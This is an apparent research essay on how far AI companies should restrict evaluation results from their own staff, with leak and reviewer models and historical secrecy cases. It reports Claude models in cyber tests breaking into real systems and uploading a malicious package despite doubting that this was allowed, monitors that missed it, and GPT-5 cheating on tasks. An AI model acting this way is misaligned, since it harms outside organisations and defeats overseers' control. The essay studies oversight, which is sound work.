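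The main result of one of those lattice papers leaked through an authorised reader. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Now It Can Be Told* that Charles Hoskinson, one of many cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the paper's title. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It doesn't reveal the text, but anyone who later sees the title can compute its hash and confirm that Hoskinson knew it. Anyone can also use the hash to test guesses, and Michael DeBono had two AI models generate plausible titles until one produced the right hash. The title named the problem and the type of algorithm, so it revealed the main result before Anthropic did.

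Hoskinson was entitled to the information and evidently didn't mean to reveal any of it. Briefing fewer experts would have made such a slip less likely, but it would also have given Anthropic fewer outside opinions on a difficult result. Models can make many well-informed guesses with little effort, which is a fairly new threat to partial secrecy. This also makes redaction riskier, because a blacked-out phrase is safe only if a model can't guess it and confirm the guess.

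Withholding the details also did harm. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes an "information vacuum" that filled with increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being exposed. People confused the withheld weakness with the published lattice work, and the price of Bitcoin fell sharply. Some of this would have happened after full publication too, but people would at least have been alarmed about the right systems.

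There is no public sign that anyone has used the weakness in an attack. This is only weak evidence that the restriction worked, because a government that found the weakness would try to hide its discovery, as the Allies did with Ultra.

### How much a head start is worth

Restricting a result delays misuse at most until a hostile actor rediscovers it or obtains it through a leak. How much the delay helps depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

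Let F be the time defenders would need to replace the vulnerable system if the company published everything at once. Attackers could then use the flaw for a period of up to F. Under secrecy, defenders usually work more slowly, because fewer of them know what to fix and it is harder to convince the others. Call the extra delay d. Attackers now get the method at time R and can use it until time F + d, so the exposed period is F + d − R, or zero if defenders finish first. As long as they don't, secrecy shortens the exposure by

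R − d.

Suppose defenders would need 8 months after full publication to fix a flaw, and a hostile rival would take 6 months to find it. Publishing would give attackers 8 months to exploit the flaw. If secrecy delays the defenders by 1 month, attackers have 3 months. If it delays them by 7 months, attackers have 9, and the company would have done better to publish. If the company tells no defenders until the rival strikes, the delay is 6 months, so attackers get the same 8 months as with publication, but 6 months later.

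In the December case, Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the replacement of their own vulnerable systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, and critical systems will be replaced sooner. If Anthropic made its discovery in October, it will secure its last systems up to nine months later. That is soon enough if a rival takes a year to make the same discovery, but too late if the rival takes four months. Everyone else who relies on the affected systems started later and has to act without seeing the evidence.

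They can still act, because the repair doesn't depend on the method. A bank can switch to the new standards knowing only that the old ones are weaker than people thought. A restriction is easiest to justify when the company can separate the fix from the attack, since d then stays small. This is also true of a software exploit, because users can install the update without the details that maintainers need.

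The head start protects digital signatures better than encrypted messages. An attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them after learning the method, so replacing the system in 2027 doesn't protect a secret sent in 2026. The ability to forge the old kind of signature is of little use once everyone has stopped accepting that kind.

Biology is harder because there is often nothing to patch, so F may be many years. If a model produces a corrected protocol for a dangerous pathogen, restricting the result mostly postpones the danger until someone with a comparable model produces the protocol again. Restriction is therefore not a permanent solution, but the prospect that someone will eventually find the protocol doesn't justify publishing it. A year without an attack is valuable even if nothing else changes, and more so if governments use the time to improve vaccines or to make companies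 that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders.

Rediscovery also affects how long a company should withhold a result from its own staff. If rediscovery takes a few months and the company reviews its restriction on a biology transcript once a year, the restriction could serve no purpose for most of that year. The company can check by rerunning the test on models that outsiders can already use without effective filters. Once those models produce the same output, withholding it from colleagues has almost no benefit.

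### When people have the model itself

A list of readers covers documents. It doesn't cover everyone who could produce the contents again.

In April 2026, Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 large companies so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, citing Bloomberg, reports that a small group in a private online forum got access anyway. They went through a system Anthropic reserved for outside vendors, partly by using the access one member had from working at an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating.

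The group could use Mythos Preview without being cleared to read its cyber results. They could ask the model to find new vulnerabilities, including ones that Anthropic's testers had never seen, whereas a leaked report would have given them a fixed set of findings, some of which software companies might already have been fixing. Whether or not the group did anything harmful, the incident shows that a contractor's login could be worth more to an attacker than an evaluation report.

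Anyone with the right model can reproduce a hidden result, so secrecy adds at most the money and time needed to do that. Reproducing each of the July attacks would cost about $100,000 and take some weeks of checking, which might deter a petty criminal but is trivial for a government. The Firefox exploits would take far less. Mythos 5.1 succeeded almost every time, so someone with unrestricted access to it and the same crashes could have recreated most of them almost immediately.

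Keeping results secret makes almost no difference to people who have a version of the model as capable and as free of filters as the one the company tested, provided they can also tell when it has succeeded. A customer using the public Claude Fable 5.1 can't easily repeat the cyber tests, because of its filters. A novice with an unfiltered model may still miss a serious error in a laboratory protocol, so a transcript with an expert's corrections would be a real help to them.

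Access to a model makes it more important to keep secret the prompts that get past its filters, since they are extremely useful but only to people who can reach the model. When millions of people use a filtered model, the company has more reason to restrict known gaps in its safeguards than to restrict exploits that the unfiltered version could reproduce in minutes. Bugs in the filters are also quick to fix, so the restriction can be short.

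Many employees at an AI company already have access to the model. Elicitation, safeguards and alignment staff may all use a version without refusals, and they can easily outnumber the people cleared to read the biology transcripts. Contractors can have similar access, as the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapon filters showed. If hundreds of people can put the same question to an unfiltered model, limiting a transcript to 20 readers slows misuse very little, and it can prevent some of those hundreds from seeing a colleague's mistake.

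The joint statement suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI see the connection between restricting findings and restricting what their models will help with. They restricted the cryptographic findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards so that their commercial and internal models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. If those safeguards work, an employee who hears a rumour about elliptic curves can't simply ask an internal model for the details, and restricting the written findings begins to have some effect.

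## How other teams find errors in an evaluation

If need-to-know limits prevent uses of information that nobody foresaw, the most serious loss is probably the chance for a colleague to notice that a result is wrong. No AI company seems to have published a direct test of this, comparing how many mistakes its staff catch under open and restricted access. But there is plenty of evidence about which mistakes evaluators make, who has caught them, and what information those people needed to catch them.

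### Where the mistakes come from

| Error | Effect on the result | Who is likely to notice | What they need to see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak elicitation | Score too low | Elicitation specialists, or anyone who has got more out of the same model | Transcripts of failed attempts, the model's tools, the number of attempts |
| Wrong threat pathway | The test measures something attackers don't need, or misses something they do | Outside subject experts, and safeguards staff who know what real users try | Threat pathway and test design |
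| Contaminated questions | Score too high | Training staff, who know what went into the data | Test questions and answers |
| Model behaves differently under test | Score too low or too high | Alignment team | Transcripts, the model's reasoning, and the model itself |
| Misconfigured environment | Score wrong in either direction, and possible harm to outsiders | Security team, and other teams that use the same software | Configuration, network logs and transcripts |
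| Miscounting or misreading | A verdict that doesn't follow from the results | Any careful reader who is new to the material | Raw results and the rules for scoring them |

The training team is best placed to spot contamination but shouldn't see the test questions. A company can instead have software search the training data for the text of the questions, so that nobody on the team reads them.

An evaluation team has trouble seeing that a threat pathway is wrong when the team chose it. Suppose evaluators assume that an attacker wants new malware, while most real attackers want help persuading an employee to give up a password. A model could fail every malware test and still be dangerous. Safeguards staff who read flagged conversations would know what attackers ask for, but they can correct the evaluators only if they know what the test assumes.

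### The same model, tested again

The clearest public examples of evaluation errors come from weak elicitation, because anyone with access to a model can try to beat the original score. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from the cyber benchmark CyberSecEval 2, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common type of memory flaw. Researchers on a later project, Naptime, gave the same model better tools and a better way of working through the problem, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

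Like OpenAI, Barnett and Thiergart treat test scores as lower bounds on what a model can do. Cross-team review can therefore show that a score was too low, if a colleague gets a higher one, but it can't confirm that the score was right.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) collects more cases. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and its successor at 0.24. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had already measured Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models, though Anthropic cautioned that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind reported about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then recalculated the score to give the model several attempts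 and got about 0.72.

Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic study. The examples show that errors can be very large but give little evidence of how common errors are.

The more basic complaint is that companies don't explain why their results indicate safety. OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests and scored close to the top of the scale on the fourth. OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, without explaining how the scores led to that conclusion. Anthropic wrote in one report that a biology test had become too easy to rule out danger. In its next report, it described the scores on that test as below the threshold and didn't mention the earlier judgement. Anyone who remembered the previous report could catch that omission without technical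 skill.

A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post argues roughly that the companies were right to set high thresholds, because models that beat experts on short tests still struggle with long real-world projects. The laboratory trial with 153 participants gives this view some support. This is a better defense of the companies' verdicts than of their reports, because a company that holds this view could say so in its reports.

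Stein-Perlman also accepts that the model in the CyberSecEval case did not have dangerous cyber abilities, so the verdict was right even though the tests were badly wrong. The same is true of several other errors that outsiders have found, so missing them has done little harm so far. Missing errors should become more harmful as models approach the thresholds, because a given mistake in the score is then more likely to change the verdict.

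### Results that two teams hold separately

Some errors can't be seen in any single team's results. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, showed this with chemistry questions. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) set out to compare what four models could do with which requests they would comply with.

They estimated ability with WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to chemical weapons. The questions are mild enough that the models almost never refused them. They measured willingness by having GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, keeping the 39 that an automated filter classed as unsafe, and having another AI system judge whether each model complied.

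| Model | Accuracy on the chemistry test | Dangerous requests it complied with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

A reader who saw only the accuracy scores would treat o1 like GPT-4o, and one who saw only the refusals would treat it like Gemini. If 60% accuracy is the danger line, GPT-4o needs better safeguards before release, while OpenAI could offer o1 through its own servers and should concentrate on preventing theft of the weights. Claude and Gemini might be safe even if anyone could download them. If the line is 80%, all four models are acceptable, but GPT-4o's weak refusals are a warning about the next model.

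The experiment used only 39 questions, so 10–15% is four to six answers. That is too few to rank the three more cautious models, although GPT-4o's roughly 20 answers are clearly different. The 60% line is arbitrary, and Bowen and colleagues offer their figures as an illustration, not a safety assessment. But the logic doesn't depend on the numbers. If a company keeps ability scores in a biology or chemistry compartment and filter failures in a safeguards compartment, each compartment holds only half of the table.

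The paper also considers the objection that a company needs only one good argument that a model is safe, so it can stop testing once it has shown that the model lacks the dangerous ability. It answers that the company will reuse its safeguards on stronger models and should find out now whether they work. That is a good reason to test both the model's abilities and its safeguards. It is also a reason to let the safeguards team read the ability scores, so the team can judge how soon the company will need to rely on the model's refusals.

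### What a competitor's testers noticed

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, partly to find blind spots in their own safety work. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 put up little resistance to requests for help with terrorist attacks, bioweapons and drug synthesis. It judged o3 better aligned than its own models. OpenAI found that Claude was more vulnerable to certain jailbreaks than OpenAI's models. In tests for made-up facts, it found that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which made it much less useful.

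It is hard to know how many of these faults were new to the company that built the model, since each company may have already known about its own model's weaknesses and accepted them. The exchange is better evidence that testers with different habits look for different faults, because each company published some that its rival had not been emphasising.

Outside testers can also introduce errors. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models, it acknowledged that its set-up may have put them at a disadvantage, especially in tasks that used external tools. Testers who don't know how to present tools to a model can easily mistake their own mistakes in the set-up for a weakness in the model. A page of notes from the people who normally run the model would help, and such notes are among the least hazardous things an evaluation produces.

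### What reviewers have to see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides outside evaluators' access into three aspects, each of which affects accuracy differently: access to the model, information about it, and time.

With black-box access, evaluators can only send the model questions and read its output, which sometimes includes its reasoning. The reasoning helps them tell a refusal from an inability. Grey-box access also lets them see some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible word, and train the model further on their own data. Training it on dangerous tasks gives a more reliable estimate of the most it can do. White-box access lets evaluators examine all of the model's internals, which they can use to find abilities that questioning would miss.

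More access mainly reduces false negatives, in which evaluators miss a dangerous ability. It can also reduce false positives, because evaluators with more time and context can rerun a surprising test before raising an alarm. The European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had a week. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with less than about three weeks usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

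A company can disclose its internal test results at three levels. At the lowest, it only makes assertions about them. For example, OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own. At the middle level, the company also shares its methods, sample sizes and margins of error. At the highest, it adds full reports and transcripts, which let evaluators check whether a low score reflects a real limit in the model's ability or a poor test.

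These judgements come from the literature and from conversations with experts. Nobody has measured how many more errors evaluators find at each level. But the scheme is useful for describing the access of a company's own staff, which can be uneven in a way that an outsider's rarely is. A safeguards engineer may be able to inspect and retrain the model, which is the deepest level of access, and still see only a summary of what the biology team found.

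METR's recent work suggests that information from the developer is becoming more important than access to the model. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on the model's ability without harder tasks. It relied partly on a little extra evidence from Anthropic. Three months later, METR (2026) had 10 business days with Mythos 5.1 and could see the model's reasoning. Its main evidence came from Anthropic, which provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. As models become too capable for the tests that outsiders can build, reviewers have to spend more of their effort checking the developer's results, so they need to see more of them.

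According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI-assisted review of GPT-5's reasoning transcripts helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of the model cheating.

Other mistakes can be found without sensitive material. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued, partly from a survey about how people used Claude Opus 4.6, that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", an error that anyone at Anthropic with the survey answers could have found within an hour. METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much. It would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

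Two reviews of the August 2026 Risk Report show how much a review depends on what the reviewer can read. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had only Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which they call relatively lightweight. An Anthropic employee who reads only the report is in much the same position. METR also had extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agrees that the risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

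METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The redactions may well be justified, but they mean almost nobody else can check METR's interpretation.

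### Who noticed the 2026 incidents

In four cyber tests, Claude models that were supposed to be in a sealed simulation reached the open internet and broke into real organisations' systems. Irregular, a testing partner, had built the environments, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. In a separate case, agents tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, were deliberately given internet access and used it against real people.

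| What happened | When | Who found it | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | Anthropic, while assembling transcripts for METR in August | About seven months |
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model did the same in three separate incidents | April at the earliest | Anthropic, on 24 July, in a review that OpenAI's disclosure prompted | Up to three or four months |
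| Agents in AISI's tests, mostly Mythos 5, took 19 unauthorised actions | 25–28 July | AISI's security team, on 28 July | Up to three days |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and had found three incidents by the next day. Until then, neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

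The transcripts already contained the evidence, and a reader would not have needed cyber expertise to see that something was wrong. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. Early in the run, the model reasoned that if the internet were real, this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then spent hundreds of steps looking for an email address, a phone number and cryptocurrency to get past the library's registration.

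Wider access to the logs would have changed little if nobody had a reason to read them. The published accounts don't mention anyone asking for the transcripts and being refused. The problem was that hardly anyone looked at them. Anthropic admits that its security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", and that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

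This is a milder version of the third prediction. The loss did come from a use that nobody had foreseen, but it happened because nobody had thought to ask the question, not because access was restricted. Once OpenAI's disclosure prompted the question, answering it took one day. If a company had limited knowledge of a similar incident to a few of its own staff, other teams would not have had that prompt.

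AISI's experience suggests that giving a security team access to network traffic can help find errors. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how general monitoring by its security team, which wasn't reviewing the evaluation, flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reading the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within about an hour. Monitoring traffic was already the security team's job, and traffic reveals very little about how to carry out an attack. AISI still considers this too slow, since monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour as it happened.

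Anthropic found the January incident almost by accident. Its July search had covered about 141,000 transcripts picked out by an AI agent, which had missed a set that also had internet access. Staff came across that set while preparing material for METR, so preparing for an outside reader exposed the error before METR had read anything. The company then ran a broader search of 481 million transcripts, in which software flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access and Claude reviewed those. In a search that large, people contribute mostly by deciding what to look for. The search found the same four incidents and nothing as bad or worse.

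Anthropic also got its explanation wrong at first. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the run the model had clearly said so only about 1% of the time.

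The July account had also described it as encouraging that the research model stopped once it realised its target was real. But when researchers reran the model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually kept attacking. Correcting these errors required complete transcripts, the models themselves and specialists in reading their internal activity, so no one could have done it from the July summary alone.

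### A model of how many reviewers to have

More reviewers catch more errors and create more chances of a leak. Suppose that an evaluation contains one error and that each reviewer has a chance q of finding it. If n reviewers work independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. Each also has a chance p of leaking the result in a given year, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n, as in the earlier calculation. If a missed error costs M and a leak costs H, the expected loss is

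M(1 − q)^n + H[1 − (1 − p)^n].

Adding a reviewer is worthwhile as long as it lowers the first term by more than it raises the second. The two effects balance at

n = ln[(H/M) × ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − q)] / ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

The table uses q = 10% and p = 0.1%, and measures the loss in units of M. Both percentages are made up to show how the model behaves.

| Reviewers | Chance that all miss the error | Chance of a leak | Loss if H = M | Loss if H = 10M |
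| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 59% | 0.5% | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 35% | 1% | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 23 | 9% | 2% | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 45 | 0.9% | 4% | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 200 | Almost 0 | 18% | 0.18 | 1.81 |

If the two costs are equal, the best number of reviewers is about 45. If a leak costs ten times as much, it is about 23. Each further tenfold rise in the cost of a leak lowers the number by about 22, so a company needs only a rough estimate of that cost to get roughly the right answer. A rough estimate of p is also enough. At the rate Grimes calculated for the PRISM programme, about 4 in a million, the best number at equal costs rises only to about 97.

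If a leak and a missed error are equally harmful, having far too few reviewers is worse than having far too many. The expected loss with ten reviewers is twice that with 200. If leaks are much more harmful than missed errors, having far too many reviewers is worse. These results assume that the evaluation contains an error. If only one evaluation in ten does, the effect is the same as making leaks ten times as harmful, and the best number of reviewers when leaks and missed errors are equally harmful drops from 45 to 23.

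The weakest assumption is that people find errors independently. People on one team share training, software and beliefs about what the model can do. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the error lies in a blind spot shared by the whole team. The best number of people on the list falls only from 45 to 41, but the expected loss rises from 0.05 to 0.35, because nobody on the team can find that error. If the company replaces ten of the 41 with people from another team who don't share the blind spot, the loss falls to about 0.15. The risk of a leak stays the same because the list is the same length.

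AI reviewers can share blind spots too. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Adding more copies of the same monitor would probably have helped very little.

### The case for a short list

The opposing view is that a few well-chosen reviewers do better than many ordinary ones. If each has a 50% chance of finding the error instead of 10%, and a leak and a missed error are equally harmful, the best number of reviewers is nine. The expected loss is then about 0.01, a fifth of the loss with 45 ordinary reviewers.

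Three people wrote METR's October review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report. The review describes an exchange in which METR and Anthropic both revised their documents several times (METR, 2025). That kind of exchange works between small groups but would be hard to run with 200 employees at once.

Most of those employees would probably never read the report. A person who doesn't read it finds no errors but can still leak it, or lose it to someone who breaks into their account. If only one reader in ten pays attention, q falls from 10% to 1%. The best number of readers in the model is then about 255, because it takes many more readers to find one who notices an error. Even with that many, the expected loss is 0.30. Anthropic's minimum of 200 would be about right in such a company, but finding readers who pay attention would be much better than adding more readers.

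Human reviewers can wrongly dismiss a warning even when they have all the access they need. Anthropic found that this had sometimes happened with flawed training environments, which automated monitors had correctly flagged and reviewers had then dismissed as false alarms.

A short list of reviewers is hard to choose because a specialist in one kind of error can miss the others. An elicitation specialist might have a 50% chance of spotting weak elicitation and almost no chance of noticing an open network connection. Suppose the six kinds of error in the first table are equally likely and each specialist can find only one kind. The best list at equal costs then has seven specialists of each kind, or 42 people, which is close to the original answer. Expertise makes each reviewer more effective, but covering every kind of error still takes almost as many people.

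The 42 people checking the evaluation don't all need the same files. The security specialists can work from network logs and the survey checkers from raw answers. Only the elicitation and alignment specialists need most of the transcripts, so a hazardous transcript might have about 14 readers.

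## What happened when secret programmes kept findings from safety staff

AI companies have restricted evaluation results for only a few years, and the public knows little about the effects. We can use the longer record of older secret programmes to test four of the predictions about need-to-know limits: that people who hold information refuse to share it too often, that the organisation misses unforeseen uses for it, that restrictions remain after the reasons for them have gone, and that staff work around them.

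### Uranium at Oak Ridge

During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project separated uranium-235, the explosive isotope, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The bomb's designers worked at Los Alamos in New Mexico, and the army wanted their knowledge to stay there. The physicist Richard Feynman recalls in his talk *Los Alamos From Below* that senior staff at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked. The people under them didn't know what they were making.

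The danger came to light because of an unrelated problem. Staff at Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring how much uranium-235 their samples contained, even with instructions from Los Alamos. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see why, over the army's objections. At the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. When they said yes, he asked whether it wouldn't explode, which shocked them.

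The army had thought about this risk but had missed a crucial fact. It knew that a bomb needed about 20 kilograms of purified uranium and that the plant would never hold that much. It didn't know that water slows neutrons down, which makes them much better at splitting uranium. In water, a small fraction of the 20 kilograms could start a reaction that would kill the people nearby with radiation. (Feynman first puts the fraction at a tenth and then at a hundredth, so the figure is rough.)

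Two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium the Oak Ridge plant could safely keep together, and Feynman took the results there. He found that the storage was even worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes piled up in one room but not the boxes just behind the wall. A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without explaining how neutrons worked. Feynman answered that nobody could follow such rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for safety unless the plant's staff were fully informed. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The staff then set up groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning the plant.

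Feynman was a gifted storyteller and is the hero of this story, but other sources support its outline. *Searching for a response* (2019), a paper about his wartime work on electronics, also says Oppenheimer sent him to Oak Ridge to prevent nuclear accidents. The official history of Los Alamos, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), confirms that the laboratory did safety calculations for two Oak Ridge plants, Y-12 and K-25. It credits the calculations to groups led by Edward Teller, who also advised the whole project on the danger.

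It is less clear how much of the danger secrecy caused. Callihan (1985), in *Comments on the "Weinberg" Issue*, was confident that K-25's designers had recognised the hazard early and guarded against it as far as anyone then knew how. Callihan had worked at K-25 and was defending his former colleagues. But he and Feynman could both be right, since Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26 Year Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge* says the problems Feynman found were at Y-12, a different plant. Hugh Paxton of Los Alamos gives another cause in an account reprinted in Schlesser (1992), *Nuclear Criticality Safety*: the plants' designers had no guidance on safe quantities because nobody yet had enough enriched material for the experiments. Secrecy kept Oak Ridge from learning what Los Alamos knew, but Los Alamos did not yet have all the information Oak Ridge needed, and neither did anyone else.

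The episode fits the third prediction closely. The army saw no reason for Oak Ridge to learn about slow neutrons, and the staff there couldn't ask about something they had never heard of. Segrè discovered the problem only because he was there for another reason.

An AI company could make the same mistake by giving its safeguards team a list of topics to block without explaining what the model did in testing. The team would then struggle to recognise a dangerous request that wasn't on the list. AI engineers do have an advantage over the Oak Ridge workers, because they know their field and can experiment with the model. Fixing the problem at Oak Ridge required revealing few secrets. Feynman explained how neutrons behave, which was elementary at Los Alamos, and the staff could make the plant safe without learning how to design a bomb.

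Some jobs don't need even that much explanation. Mary Anne Bufard, who worked in an Oak Ridge laundry, recalled on a 1947 radio programme that she held uniforms up to an instrument and sent back any that made it click. She was checking for radiation, and could do it properly without being told. An unexplained rule works well when workers can apply it with an instrument, but badly when they have to recognise a new kind of danger. Paxton similarly says that detailed safety rules written by distant officials encourage workers to assume that someone else is looking after them.

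### Open discussion inside the Los Alamos fence

General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, still defended compartmentalization in his 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*. He called it "the very heart of security" and argued that it also made people more efficient by keeping them to their own work. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between sites without his permission.

The official history by Hawkins and colleagues gives reasons to doubt the claim about efficiency. Under an agreement from June 1943, named representatives from Los Alamos could ask the project's Chicago laboratory when small experimental amounts of uranium-235 and plutonium would arrive. They couldn't discuss when there would be enough for production, and only three people at Los Alamos were to receive those estimates. That summer's estimates were vague and contradictory, and the Los Alamos governing board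 complained that it couldn't schedule research and that delays were certain. Oppenheimer got permission to visit the Oak Ridge production plants in November. The history doesn't quantify the delays, and the board had an interest in blaming the rules.

The army let scientists talk freely inside Los Alamos in return for an isolated site and stricter controls around it. Many of the scientists had done other war research and had come to hate compartmentalization. The weekly colloquium was the greatest security risk, because anyone who attended regularly would learn almost everything. Hawkins and colleagues admit that it was also hard to justify on narrow technical grounds. Speakers reduced the risk by leaving out some quantities and details of mainly military value.

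This openness helped the laboratory find errors. In May 1944, the British physicist Geoffrey Taylor visited and explained that the boundary between two materials becomes unstable when the lighter one pushes the heavier. The laboratory's bomb design relied on that kind of push, and its theorists were mostly nuclear physicists with little experience of fluids. Taylor's warning was one of two developments that radically changed the design programme. Nobody could have known to ask for it, but a good need-to-know system might still have admitted Taylor, since the laboratory knew it was short of people with his expertise.

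Only people with scientific degrees or equivalent training could attend the colloquium. The army had sent technically gifted young men to run the laboratory's calculating machines without telling them what the numbers meant. When Feynman took over the group, it had solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got special permission for him to explain the work to them, they solved nine problems in three months. They worked at night without supervision and invented better methods.

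Feynman gives all the credit to the explanation, but the group also had a new leader and had learned to run two or three problems at once. The previous leader had become absorbed in playing with the machines and had stopped supervising. The ninefold gain is therefore an upper limit on the explanation's effect. The case is still a useful warning for a company that gives full reports only to "technical employees", because job titles and degrees don't reliably show who can improve the work.

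Los Alamos is also good evidence for the fifth prediction. Workmen cut a hole in the fence because they didn't want to walk round to the gate. After the war, the official who decided which documents to declassify grew tired of walking to the library, where armed guards protected the vault. He had every document copied and kept the copies in nine filing cabinets in his office. All nine had the same combination, 27-18-28, the first digits of the constant e, and Feynman guessed it. In an AI company, a researcher who finds the approved system for reading transcripts too slow might copy them into an ordinary shared folder.

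Even people who knew about a danger were not always careful. Los Alamos scientists experimented with nearly critical amounts of material, and Hawkins and colleagues write that this work seemed so safe that people became overconfident. One accident exposed four people to heavy radiation and another killed someone. In 1946, Louis Slotin, who understood the danger as well as anyone and had advised Oak Ridge on these experiments, died in a further accident. According to Paxton, the laboratory switched to remote control only after his death.

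### The duty to share after 2001

Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers of 11 September 2001, had attended a meeting in Malaysia in January 2000 that the CIA was watching. According to *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), CIA and FBI staff met FBI investigators in New York in June 2001 and showed them photographs from Malaysia. A CIA analyst at the New York meeting knew more about Mihdhar than the investigators did, but volunteered nothing. He later said he wasn't authorised to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. An FBI analyst assumed that he would have spoken up if he had known anything. Mihdhar got a new American visa two days after the New York meeting.

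In late August, FBI headquarters told one of those investigators that he couldn't join the search for Mihdhar because of rules separating intelligence from criminal cases. The commission found that everyone involved had misunderstood the rules, which allowed him to join. The National Security Agency had approved passing its information to the investigator.

This is strong evidence for the second prediction. The refusal was a mistake under the rules in force that day, although the commission was judging in hindsight and nobody can know whether the investigator would have found Mihdhar in time. The commission also blamed the incentives, since officials who shared too much risked punishment, but "There are no punishments for not sharing information." It criticised need-to-know for assuming that someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information.

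The evidence for the fourth prediction is more indirect. The rules separating intelligence from criminal cases dated from 1995, and the commission found that officials began to misapply them almost immediately. Officials came to apply the restriction well beyond its written limits, though no one had ordered them to. That is different from creating new compartments and failing to close old ones.

Congress passed a law in 2004 to increase information sharing. In January 2009, the Director of National Intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 501, which gave those who hold information a duty to provide it. The State Department had made its cables available on the military's secret network as part of the same effort. When WikiLeaks published some of these cables in 2010, the White House told agencies to limit everyone's access to what their job required. In October 2011, Executive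 Order 13587 required agencies to set up programmes to detect insider threats.

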